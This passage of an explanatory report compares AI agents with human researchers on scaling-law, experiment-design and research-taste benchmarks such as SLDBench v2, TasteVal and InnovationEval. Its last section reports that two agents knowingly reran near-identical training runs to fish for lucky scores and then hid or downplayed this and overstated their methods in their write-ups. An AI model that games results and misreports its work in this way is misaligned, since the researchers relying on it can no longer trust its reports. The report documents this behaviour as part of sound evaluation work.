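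R² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of the average)

A perfect formula scores 1, one that predicts no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the scenario with altered copies of the input, all ten formulas scored about 1. For learning rate and batch size, they scored from −0.99 to 0.75, even with all the training data. Some formulas probably ranked where they did partly because of the fitting code that originally came with them.

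SLDAgent's results favour the iteration view for this part of the work. However, an agent that beats a published law hasn't necessarily outperformed its inventors, who often had to collect the data first and may not have tried hundreds of alternatives.

### Paying for the evidence

SLDBench v2 has a passive version, which supplies all the results as before, and an active version. In the active version, the agent sees a catalogue listing the settings and price of each past experiment, but not its result. The price is usually the training compute. An attempt goes like this:

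1. The agent chooses a batch of experiments and pays for them.
2. The benchmark reveals their recorded results.
3. The agent revises its formula, then buys another batch or stops.
4. The benchmark scores the final formula on larger runs that the agent could not buy.

Nothing is trained during the test, so an agent can use a simulated 10^20 FLOPs while the only real compute goes to running the agent. Both versions use the same hidden test runs.

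Meng and colleagues collected 127 scenarios and found 60 with enough candidate experiments, varying enough in compute, for the choice among them to matter. They kept the 30 on which a standard power law scored no more than 0.8 even when fitted to all the data. This selection makes the tasks harder than usual and favours anyone who tries something other than a standard law. The tasks cover language-model loss, benchmark accuracy, image models, translation and protein models. In the median task, the largest experiment uses 9,510 times as much compute as the smallest. The training runs behind just two of the 14 data sources used at least 1.09 × 10^23 FLOPs, almost a fifth of the compute used to train Gopher.

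Eight AI systems attempted every task three times, for 720 runs in each version. Each run had an hour, two processors and no internet access.

| System | Median R², passive | Median R², active | Median share of full cost spent | Active runs with R² of 0 or less, or no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% | 21% |
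| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% | 34% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% | 36% |

Every system did worse when it had to buy its data. Each system's typical squared error was 1.5 to 4.7 times as high as in the passive version. Across all systems, the share of runs that did no better than predicting the test average or got no score rose from 11.4% to 31.7%. The share with an R² above 0.9 fell from 19.3% to 8.2%.

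The systems score about the same on the passive version, and their ranking on it poorly predicts their ranking on the active version. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best passive median but the second-worst active median, so an agent can be good at fitting curves without being good at choosing which data points it needs.

The agents lost accuracy because of the data they didn't buy, not because they bought it in stages. In 67 active runs that had a passive run to compare with, the agent bought the whole catalogue, and the median difference in R² between the two was close to zero.

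However, the agents' instructions set no budget and said only that the benchmark would report spending alongside accuracy. Spending didn't lower the score, so an agent could have bought everything and done about as well as in the passive version. Part of the drop therefore comes from agents limiting their spending when the score didn't reward it. Real researchers also have to save compute, and Claude Opus 5.5 showed that a small purchase can be enough. But a law that predicts worse than a plain average isn't useful, even if the agent spent little to find it.

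The agents could often find good combinations of data and formula, but not reliably. When only the best of three attempts at each task was counted, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a median R² of 0.758 in the active version and 0.755 in the passive one, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.744 and 0.774. But only the hidden test runs show which attempt was best, so a company would have to choose among three conflicting forecasts before its large run. On 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the system, R² was positive in some attempts and negative in others.

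### An exponent that two points could not test

Task T22 shows how experiments that use little compute can mislead an agent. The goal is to predict a model's error when it labels the parts of an image. The data cover CLIP and MaMMUT, two methods of training models on images and their captions. The runs fall into 22 groups, one for each combination of 11 model designs and the two methods. The catalogue has 173 experiments, none with more than 640 million training examples. The 58 test runs use between 640 million and 3.07 billion examples.

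In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought all eight experiments in each of four cheap groups to learn the shape of the curve. In 14 other groups it bought only two each, with 1.28 million and 3.07 million examples. It bought between three and six in each of the remaining four. In total, it bought 78 experiments for 4.4% of the full cost and submitted this formula:

error = E + A × D^(−0.05)

D is the number of training examples. E and A could differ between groups, but the agent used the same exponent, −0.05, for all of them.

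With the exponent fixed, two points determine E and A exactly, so the curve would pass through both points with almost any exponent. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that −0.05 was right for those groups.

The choice of exponent strongly affects predictions for the largest test runs. D grew by a factor of 2.4 between the two purchased points, and the largest test runs used 1,000 times as many examples as the larger of those points. With an exponent of −0.05, the formula predicts that the error will change 6.5 times as much from the larger point to the largest runs as it did between the two points. With −0.2, it predicts 3.9 times as much. Measurement errors are multiplied too, so with an exponent of −0.05, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two points puts the prediction for the largest runs off by 0.065.

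The R² was −10.8, so the squared error was nearly 12 times that of predicting the test average. The 14 groups with two points accounted for 96% of the squared error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical prediction missed by 0.29 in the worst group and by between 0.02 and 0.06 in the four fully sampled groups.

The hypothesis that the groups share an exponent was reasonable, and would have saved a lot of compute if true, but the agent was wrong not to check it. As Meng and colleagues point out, a few larger experiments in the thinly sampled groups could have tested whether the exponent carried over, and the agent was free to run them.

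Agents also failed to sample some combinations of settings. On a task about batch size and learning rate, Hy4-Preview sampled 51 points in one run, 30 of them at a batch size of 2. It sampled none at batch sizes of 64 or 128 with a learning rate of 0.0001, although the test included both combinations, and it scored an R² of −83.3.

### Why spread in scale beats cheap coverage

Meng and colleagues also tested four simple buying rules, without an agent, to see which purchases are useful. None of the rules used results to choose experiments, and the researchers fitted the same standard power law every time. Cheapest-first buys experiments in order of increasing price, and Random buys them in random order. Cheapest-per-group cycles through the groups of experiments, buying the cheapest remaining one in each. Price-spread also cycles through the groups, but it starts with the cheapest and most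 expensive experiments in each and then fills in the middle.

| Share of full cost | Cheapest-first | Random | Cheapest-per-group | Price-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.81 | −0.08 | −1.46 | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The figures are median R² over the 30 tasks. With the full catalogue, the law scored 0.455.

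Cheapest-per-group did worst at every budget, even though it covers every group early. Price-spread visits the groups in the same order and did much better just by including more expensive experiments. Random buying did about as well as price-spread, probably because it also draws from the whole price range.

The algebra of fitting a straight line helps to explain this, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show. Suppose the loss follows a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and a team measures it at K different scales. The predicted loss at a larger scale is then a weighted sum of the measured ones, and the weight of each measurement is

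h = 1/K + (u* − m)(u − m)/S

Here u is the logarithm of the measured scale, u* is the logarithm of the target scale, m is the average of the measured u values, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. With four scales evenly spaced in u and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error in the largest run therefore shifts the prediction by the same amount, and an error in the second-smallest run doesn't affect it.

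The same algebra shows how much a narrow range of compute increases the prediction error. Suppose four runs have independent errors of equal size, and the target is 10,000 times as large as the smallest run. If each run uses twice as much compute as the one before, the error in the prediction is about 5.3 times the error in a single measurement. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, the prediction error is only 1.2 times the error in a single measurement.

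Repeating the four narrow runs about 19 times each would match the wider set's precision with roughly a quarter of the compute, so it would be the better choice if the line were straight. But repeating small runs can't show whether the trend bends at larger scales. The wider set gives at least some chance of detecting a bend. In T22, the problem was a wrong assumption about the curve, which more points at the same small scales would not have revealed.

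The agents' purchases partly fit this pattern. All eight systems tended to start with cheap experiments and move to more expensive ones. Claude Opus 5.5 moved furthest up the price range by its last batch. It was also the most likely to leave out a whole group (in 20% of its runs), but it still had the best active median. Eight systems are too few to prove that its purchases explain why it won, though the buying rules would lead us to expect that.

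Higher spending generally reduced the risk of failure but didn't guarantee a good result. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost the same median cost, but their median R² values were 0.555 and 0.235 respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending was erratic, at less than 1% of the full cost in 22% of its runs and more than 90% in 28%. The four strongest systems did better with partial data than the standard law did with the whole catalogue, partly because Meng and colleagues had picked tasks on which the standard law did badly.

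### Choosing experiments when the formula is known

When someone has already chosen the formula, a statistical program can do much of the buying. Li and colleagues' SL² method ("Scaling Laws, Spend Less") works in four steps:

1. Buy a small set of the cheapest experiments, about 2.5 for each coefficient in the formula.
2. Fit the formula from 64 different starting points, and keep the distinct fits that are plausible but may extrapolate differently.
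3. For every remaining experiment, estimate how much its result would reduce the uncertainty about the expensive target runs. This covers both disagreement between the fits and uncertainty within each one.
4. Divide that estimate by the price raised to the power 0.4, buy the experiment with the highest score, and start again from step 2.

The team tested SL² on 65 formulas across eight tasks, including the six from SLDBench. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the full cost for six tasks, and 20%, 35% and 50% for two tasks with more uniform prices. These are averages of the R² scores for the eight tasks:

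| Buying rule | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest-first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| V-optimal design | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

V-optimal design, a classical statistical rule, also tries to reduce uncertainty in the target region, but it relies only on the single best fit so far. SL² is slightly better overall. Most of the gain over choosing cheap or random experiments comes from choosing them for the information they would provide about the target, which both methods do.

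With the largest budget, SL² even beat a fit to all the data, which averaged 0.71. This is possible because no formula is exactly right, so a large number of low-compute runs can make the curve fit small models better and large ones worse. Avoiding low-compute runs isn't enough, though. Using only the half of the experiments that used the most compute gave an average of 0.61, and using only the half that used the least gave 0.32.

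On the task with the most candidates, SL² took about 1.3 seconds to choose each experiment. This is some evidence against the judgement view, because once the formula and target are settled, choosing expensive runs is largely a matter of calculation rather than taste. An agent could use such a program as a tool, as a human researcher would.

However, the method depends on having a formula that fits well. The team left out SLDBench's U-shaped scenario because the available formulas fitted badly even with all the data. They also warn that SL² may be unreliable if performance changes abruptly beyond the range of the pilot runs. The method plans only one purchase ahead. In SLDBench v2, the agent has to find the formula and choose the data at the same time, so an early mistake in one can spoil the other.

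Researchers can also save compute by stopping unpromising runs early. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) start training many models and, after each round, give more compute only to the most promising. Their program predicts how each model's loss will develop, because small models improve quickly at first and would otherwise look better than they are. They report using up to 98.7% less compute than training every model in full. SLDBench v2 doesn't test this skill, because the agent buys recorded results and has no live runs to stop.

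### Which human judgements the tests cover

The benchmarks cover some of the judgements behind the first scaling laws much better than others.

| Judgement | What the agent had to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nothing, because the task names what to predict | None |
| Choosing the range of experiments | Choose from a fixed catalogue | Mixed, with large differences between attempts |
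| Choosing the controls | Very little, because the runs already exist | Almost none |
| Choosing the formula | Choose any formula and fitting method | Good when all the data are given |
| Deciding when to trust the extrapolation | Decide when to stop buying | Often poor, but tested only indirectly |

The last row is indirect because the agent has to submit a formula and gets no credit for saying that its data can't support a prediction 1,000 times further out. A good researcher would sometimes refuse to make that prediction or ask for one more large run.

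Lourie and colleagues give an example of how hard that decision can be. They compared transformers that apply normalization before each block (pre-norm) with transformers that apply it after (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the range they tested. Curves fitted with a separate loss floor for each design suggested that post-norm would eventually overtake it, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they fitted the same data with a shared floor. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the tested range, where the curves are most reliable. SLDBench v2 does not require agents to defend a choice like that.

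Controls matter most in small models. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size at each model size. They saw no scaling law with four combinations per size, a visible one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Their smallest models, with about 4 million parameters, train in under an hour on a single chip, so an agent could easily do this tuning. But it would first have to realise that a missing trend might come from bad settings rather than a bad idea. In SLDBench v2, other people have already chosen the settings, so the agent's results depend on how well they chose.

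These benchmarks also didn't require an agent to invent an experimental design like isoFLOP. An agent could select a set of equal-compute runs if the catalogue contained one, but it couldn't create one.

Even reusing the design takes decisions that SLDBench v2 leaves out. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies it to programs that learn to play games such as Starpilot. The researchers chose six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs and varied the network's width but not its depth. They took the learning rates and batch sizes from scaling laws they had fitted earlier, and repeated each configuration with ten random seeds. They also had to decide how to measure performance before they could fit a curve. They chose Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and calculated them by putting the trained programs in a league. For Starpilot, the fitted law overestimated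 the best model size by 31% on the study's measure of size, but a model of the predicted size performed almost as well as the best one.

Another gap is whether agents can propose new runs. The SLDBench v2 catalogue contains only experiments that somebody once thought worth running, which excludes many bad choices but also unusual experiments that might settle the question. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) goes a little further by letting an agent choose the learning rate, width, depth, dropout and dataset size. Partway through, the user changes the goal from the lowest loss within a budget to the best trade-offs between loss and compute across a range of budgets. But the results come from a formula, not from training models. The agent is also looking for good settings, so the test doesn't show whether it can choose runs that help predict how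 larger models will behave.

### The missing human baseline

Meng and colleagues compare the agents with a standard law and with simple buying rules, but report no results from people attempting the same tasks. Lin and colleagues use published laws for their comparison with human work, and the people who devised those laws were not working under the benchmark's conditions.

The nearest human comparison is in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks used to compare agents with human experts. One of its tasks is a scaling-law experiment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most clearly over the Gemini 2.5 models. The model's overall score was still well below the alert threshold in the company's safety rules. The improvement over Gemini 2.5 doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro compares with a person on the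 scaling-law task.

Without a human baseline, it is hard to say how bad a median R² of 0.57 is. The tasks are difficult, an hour is short, and published scaling-law studies often have serious flaws. Experienced researchers given the same catalogue might choose far better experiments, or they might make the same mistake as DeepSeek V4 Pro in T22. A fair comparison would give people the same one-hour limit, software and instructions about spending. It would also need several attempts per task, since the agents' results varied so much between attempts.

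## Can agents choose experiments as well as experts?

SLDBench v2 has no human results, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models the same research tasks, compute and programming help. Both groups had to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. These skills make up experimental taste, which is the part of research taste other than choosing the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts with less than half the compute.

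### Separating ideas from code

Most tests of AI research reward good programming as well as good experiments. To separate the two, Jaffe and Sherburn split each attempt between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words but can't write or run the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. One AI monitor returns a description to the Researcher if it is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another checks that the Coder's reports contain no advice.

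Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours overall. Experiments run one at a time, and the Researcher's thinking time doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher sees each submission's score on a validation set, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused task. It supplies about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Researcher chooses 500 million tokens to train a model with 33.5 million parameters, and the score is the average loss across the languages, with each counted equally. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share of the training tokens. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so this means going through the Zulu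 text more than four times. The Researcher could then try filtering out spam or changing the shares. By the 6ND shortcut, each training run takes about 10^17 FLOPs, or a few minutes on an H100.

The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the baseline. A model therefore has to compete with the best of about three experts, which is harder than matching a typical one.

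### How the compute multiplier works

The compute multiplier is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, with each measured up to the point where they reached the same score. That score is the lower of their two final scores, because both reached it. Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours of computing. If the model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

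Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1.

A direct comparison works badly for models far above or below the experts' level. For example, once a model has passed the experts' best score, further improvement doesn't raise its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5, then convert the result into a comparison with the experts, using models they can compare with both. This makes the figure for Opus 5.5 partly indirect. The trend is about the same when they compare every model directly with the experts.

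A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean a company could get the same result in the same time with half as many chips, because each experiment in TasteVal can build on the one before.

### How the models did

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
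| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

The best human attempts count as 1 in both columns of results. The experts needed less than three hours of computing to match what o1 achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that is clearly more efficient than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the models' results vary greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its multiplier.

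Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper. An attempt cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money, and the experts did not overtake it at any budget in the tested range.

This result differs greatly from METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people overtook Opus 4.8 at about $3,300. Opus 5.5 is newer, but the tasks differ too. METR's agents started from code that people had been improving for two years, while everyone in TasteVal starts with a new problem, where many easy gains remain. The apple-picking model predicts that agents will look best under those conditions, so a company with a mature training recipe shouldn't assume that Opus 5.5 would be 2.3 times as efficient as its own researchers.

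### Why the two trends differ

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no statistically significant change in rate. Jaffe and Sherburn use the faster trend in two models of AI takeoff, so it matters what that trend measures.

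Both trends can be right because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the computing time doubles, so that it is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25, because the expert reached that score in a quarter of the time. Suppose a better model always scores 0.1 more than the expert did at the same point. It reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, and it finishes at 1.1. Its final score is 38% higher than the first model's, but its multiplier is eight times as high.

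The real figures look much like this. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score by about 63%.

The shape of the curve may also explain some of the acceleration. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose by 0.31 and the multiplier rose 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, the score again rose by 0.31, but the multiplier tripled. Near the experts' level, each further improvement takes a person many hours, so a model that makes the same improvement saves a lot of compute. Part of the break in late 2025 therefore probably comes from models reaching the flat part of the curve, rather than from a sudden change in how fast their skill was improving.

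The saving still helps anyone who wants an expert-quality result sooner. The final scores are the better measure of whether agents can get better results than experts, and even Opus 5.5 is only 14% ahead on those.

### What the better models do differently

Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Newer models are more likely to keep finding improvements. Fable 5.1 improved its test score after the first 30 hours of computing in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

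There is some evidence that thinking more about each experiment helps. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it read more widely. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

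Running more experiments seemed to matter less. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, it completed about three times as many training runs in the same 40 hours as when it worked through the Coder. Its multiplier was 0.80 with its own code and 0.84 with the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the view that progress comes mostly from running many quick trials.

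The models' one important weakness was in accounting for noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human attempts, researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. If someone tests 20 useless changes once each, the best of them will typically look almost two standard deviations better than the average, so a researcher who doesn't check for noise will adopt changes that do nothing.

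This mistake may matter less in TasteVal than in real research. When the submission is a trained model, a lucky training run produces a model that really is slightly better, which scores higher on the test. But the luck would not carry over to a larger run with the same method.

### No inventions, from models or people

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A "tuned" submission follows a known recipe, and a "composed" one combines known components in a new way. A "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, while an "invented" one has a structural component that isn't in the literature.

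None of the 540 submissions was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts, including failed ones, and found no inventions either. Most attempts with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed submissions, while less efficient attempts mostly tuned existing recipes. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A good score on these tasks therefore didn't require a new idea, and the result doesn't show that people are more inventive than models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time to develop a new idea, or combining known methods may have been the sensible choice. In the later part of the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had far longer, a third of the records came from inventions.

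### When the score is hidden

Each TasteVal task gives the Researcher an exact measure of progress, but in real research people often have to devise their own. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made new versions of four tasks. They gave the Researcher no validation data and no scores, and told it only that a hidden score existed.

Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are large, but with only four tasks neither is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who had worked with visible scores and might have lost just as much without them.

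In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5 often guessed what the hidden data would be like and looked for similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a hidden score is much closer to the judgement behind scaling laws, where the researcher has to decide which small-scale measurements are informative about a large model.

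### Predicting results without running the experiment

A researcher with good judgement can skip some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the model could make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. The model read a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and predicted the experiment's validation score.

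They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. For example, if scores had been changing by about 0.02, a prediction that was off by 0.01 counts as an error of 0.5. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. No predictor could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time.

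Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts the error near 0.41. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. Their curve assumes that models will eventually predict as well as noise allows, so the forecast doesn't account for the possibility that progress stops before that limit.

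This steady improvement looks slow compared with the compute multiplier, which rose eightfold in less than a year. The recent gains in efficiency probably came mostly from proposing better experiments and making better use of the results, and less from predicting the results. Weak prediction is a small handicap when an experiment takes an hour, but a much bigger one when it is a training run the size of Gopher's.

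### Taste or optimization?

The machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have objected that TasteVal measures how well a model optimizes a metric rather than its taste. The evidence above supports much of this objection. The model chooses neither the problem nor the score, and the tasks don't reward anything deeper than a good combination of known methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn concede most of these points. They say their benchmark leaves out the choice of problem, and that progress on it has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The tasks need only one chip and no coordination with other researchers. All of this could make the models look better than they would in a leading laboratory. But the comparison may also understate the models' ability, because Jaffe and Sherburn did little to get the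 best out of them and the experts' attempts cost about 30 times as much as the models'.

But optimizing a metric within 40 hours still takes good choices. Every model had the same Coder and chip, yet the experts could match o1's result in under three hours and couldn't match Opus 5.5's in 40. The models differ in how they choose experiments and what they learn from them, which most researchers would call part of taste. The objection is right about the wider term "research taste", because that also includes choosing the right thing to optimize.

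### Choosing what to work on

*TastyBench*, a post from December 2025, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what research problem to pursue, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. The evidence on strategic taste is less favourable to the models, but it is also much weaker.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which research proposals experienced people prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.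 For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

Fable 5 did best, at 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%. With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance. The other models weren't distinguishable from chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. These results show no sign of the rapid progress that TasteVal found.

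Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in answer to a question. The models failed partly because they focused on how well the proposal answered it, even though they, like the human researchers, were told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think.

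The bigger problem is that the labels are the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which research was worth doing, so a model could disagree with the labels and be right. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance. They spent around six minutes alone with each proposal and four more discussing it, while the models had no discussion.

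### A test from political science

The same contrast between designs and questions also appears in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's doctoral advisor. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which answer would teach us more about something important.

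Graders preferred the designs in GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is a poor way to find out what the policy caused. Almost all new models from January 2026 onward beat Snyder's published designs. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. But the models mostly still did worse than Snyder on the importance of their questions.

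This happened around the same time as the break in TasteVal's multiplier, and it suggests that models' skill at designing studies extends beyond tasks with an automatic score. But the comparison covers only the proposals. Snyder had to make his designs work with real data, and a plan that looks convincing can fail when someone tries it.

The result on questions is also hard to interpret because Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. They suggest that models may lack a sense of what matters, or that the quality of a question in their field is too vague to measure. Without such agreement, the scores can't show which explanation is right.

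Strategic taste should be easier to test in machine learning, because some choices of question eventually produce a clear result. In 2021, experts might well have disagreed about whether to re-examine how to split compute between model size and data. They had much less to argue about once a 70-billion-parameter model had beaten one four times its size. A test of strategic taste could use results like that as its answers, as long as the models being tested hadn't read about them. TASTE uses people's opinions of proposals instead, so it can't reward a model for spotting a good question that experts would dismiss.

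### How long is a TasteVal task?

TasteVal measures the ability to choose good experiments when feedback is quick much more than it measures long-horizon judgement. The experts spent a median of 67 hours on each attempt, but individual experiments gave results quickly. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, or one for every 1.7 hours of computing, so it could test an idea and, if it was bad, try something else the same day.

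The tasks also don't test whether a gain survives at larger scale, so a method that helps small models but harms large ones would get full credit. The Researcher is scored on the same kind of submission it has been testing all along, so it never has to predict how a larger model will perform.

The budget is also too small for most scaling-law research. An H100 can perform at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs in 40 hours, about a twentieth of what DeepMind used for a single training run at the largest of its nine isoFLOP budgets. Even the low-compute study in which Porian and colleagues predicted Chinchilla's size from small models used at least two and a half times as much compute as the H100 could provide. An agent as efficient as Opus 5.5 could have helped them tune those small models, which was a large part of the work, but they would still have had to decide whether to extrapolate 23,000-fold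 and trust the result.

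## Can agents originate a new method?

The TasteVal tasks didn't require a new method, and neither the models nor the experts invented one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has since tested agents on a task that does require one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, InnovationEval, in which agents had to devise a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Two models that had never seen the paper on that technique fell far short. Newer models that probably had seen it also fell far short, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem.

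### Trying to match SDPO

The published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training method, used after a model has learned from general text. With SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

Owen and Bye asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the computing time in a TasteVal attempt, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and decide when to stop.

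GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Fable 5, whose technique brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. The gain within scope, comparing scores after similar training times, was 15% of SDPO's. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

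Both models made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their new mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or came from existing work. Anyone using these agents for research would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

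The evaluation covers only one task, and SDPO may be unusually hard to match. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the evaluation with other innovations. They also think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded. More tasks chosen the same way would have the same bias. Nobody knows how many human teams would find something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions, but most would probably fail. So the result shows that these agents couldn't match a successful paper, which is harder than matching an average research team.

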